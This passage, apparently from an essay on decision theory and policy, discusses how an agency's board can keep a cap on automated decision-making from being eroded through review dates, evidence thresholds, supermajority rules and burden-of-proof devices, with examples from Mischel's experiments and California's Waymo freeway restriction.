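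Holton supports this with the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. Children who could see the cookies were much worse at waiting, whichever reward they were looking at. Those who waited longest covered their eyes, sang or fell asleep. Reminding themselves of the plan now and then did no harm. A board could likewise reread its reasons for the limit every year without inviting the official to present the savings from step 31.

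Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, doubts that a commitment not to reconsider can keep someone to a resolution. If the only sensible way to get something tempting is to reconsider, then reconsidering becomes just as tempting. Someone who badly wants to watch another episode will also want to reconsider her resolution to switch off the television. Liberman proposes replacing the commitment not to reconsider with a desire to keep the resolution.

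Her objection applies to any procedure for revising the agency's limit, because a ministry that wants the savings will also want an easier procedure. But unlike a single person, the agency can let somebody who gains nothing from the savings, such as an independent auditor, decide whether to reopen the question, while the board still decides where the limit should go. The auditor could apply a test that Liberman quotes from the philosopher Brian Hedden and reopen deliberation only if there is strong evidence "that this case is different".

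### Procedures that can slide too

A fixed review date is the simplest way to avoid constantly reconsidering the limit. Williamson warned that people tend to reconsider plans when they are most tempted to drop them. A date set years ahead avoids that, although a supplier can time its best announcement to match. A fixed date can also delay a needed change. If harm falls by 25% just after a review, waiting three years for the next one costs the agency $3.75 million. When people are being injured in the meantime, three years is probably too long.

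A board can also bring its review dates forward little by little. Suppose it reviews the limit every three years and may raise it by at most five points each time. Going from 30% to 50% would take at least 12 years. If the first review shortens the wait to two years and the second shortens it to one, the agency could get there in seven, and each change to the timetable would look like a minor administrative adjustment.

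The directors could instead set a threshold of evidence in advance. They might agree to consider a 40% limit once wrong refusals fall below 30 per 10,000 claims and officers pass the month-long exercise. This answers the worry about careful planners, because the directors have now decided how to respond to the improvement they foresaw. It also gives the supplier a definite target, which can be useful but can also lead it to improve its score on the chosen measure and neglect everything else. A threshold for average injury crashes, for example, would not have captured Waymo's trouble with construction zones.

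The official will first ask why 31 errors per 10,000 isn't good enough. If the directors hold firm, he can have the system tested again. Suppose an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck. With one attempt a year, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten years. Requiring two independent passes in the same year cuts that to about 10%. So besides fixing the threshold, the rule has to limit the number of attempts or raise the standard after a failure.

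Requiring a larger majority only partly protects a limit. Suppose each of five directors independently has a 60% chance of favouring an increase. A simple majority approves it 68% of the time, and a four-vote rule approves it 34% of the time. But if the ministry asks every year for ten years, the chance that at least one increase passes under the four-vote rule is 98%. The rule also treats the official's two requests alike, because it requires the same number of votes whatever the evidence. A board that finds the rule inconvenient may call an increase a "pilot", which needs only three votes, and then extend the pilot. The four-vote rule therefore needs to cover pilots and any change to the rule.

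The fourth device is the burden of proof, which California has used. According to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026), the restriction stays until Waymo proves that it has fixed the problems, so the department doesn't have to keep proving that they remain. The agency should put the burden on whoever wants to hand over more decisions, whatever its current level. Putting it on whoever wants to change the level seems right while the agency is at 30%, but once the agency reaches 40%, the burden would fall on a director who wants to go back, which would protect the higher level.

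The standard of evidence can also slip. If the board accepted two years of results last time, the official will offer 23 months this time, since one month hardly matters. An auditor can resist this by comparing the evidence in each request with what the board required for its first increase, rather than with what it accepted most recently.

Tightening a limit can be quicker than loosening it. California acted six days after the cars drove into the construction closure, with little disruption because people can still drive on freeways. The agency's directors can order a lower limit just as quickly, but from 60% they would have to wait six years for enough trained officers to carry it out. An increase that takes years to reverse needs stronger evidence than one the agency could undo in a week.
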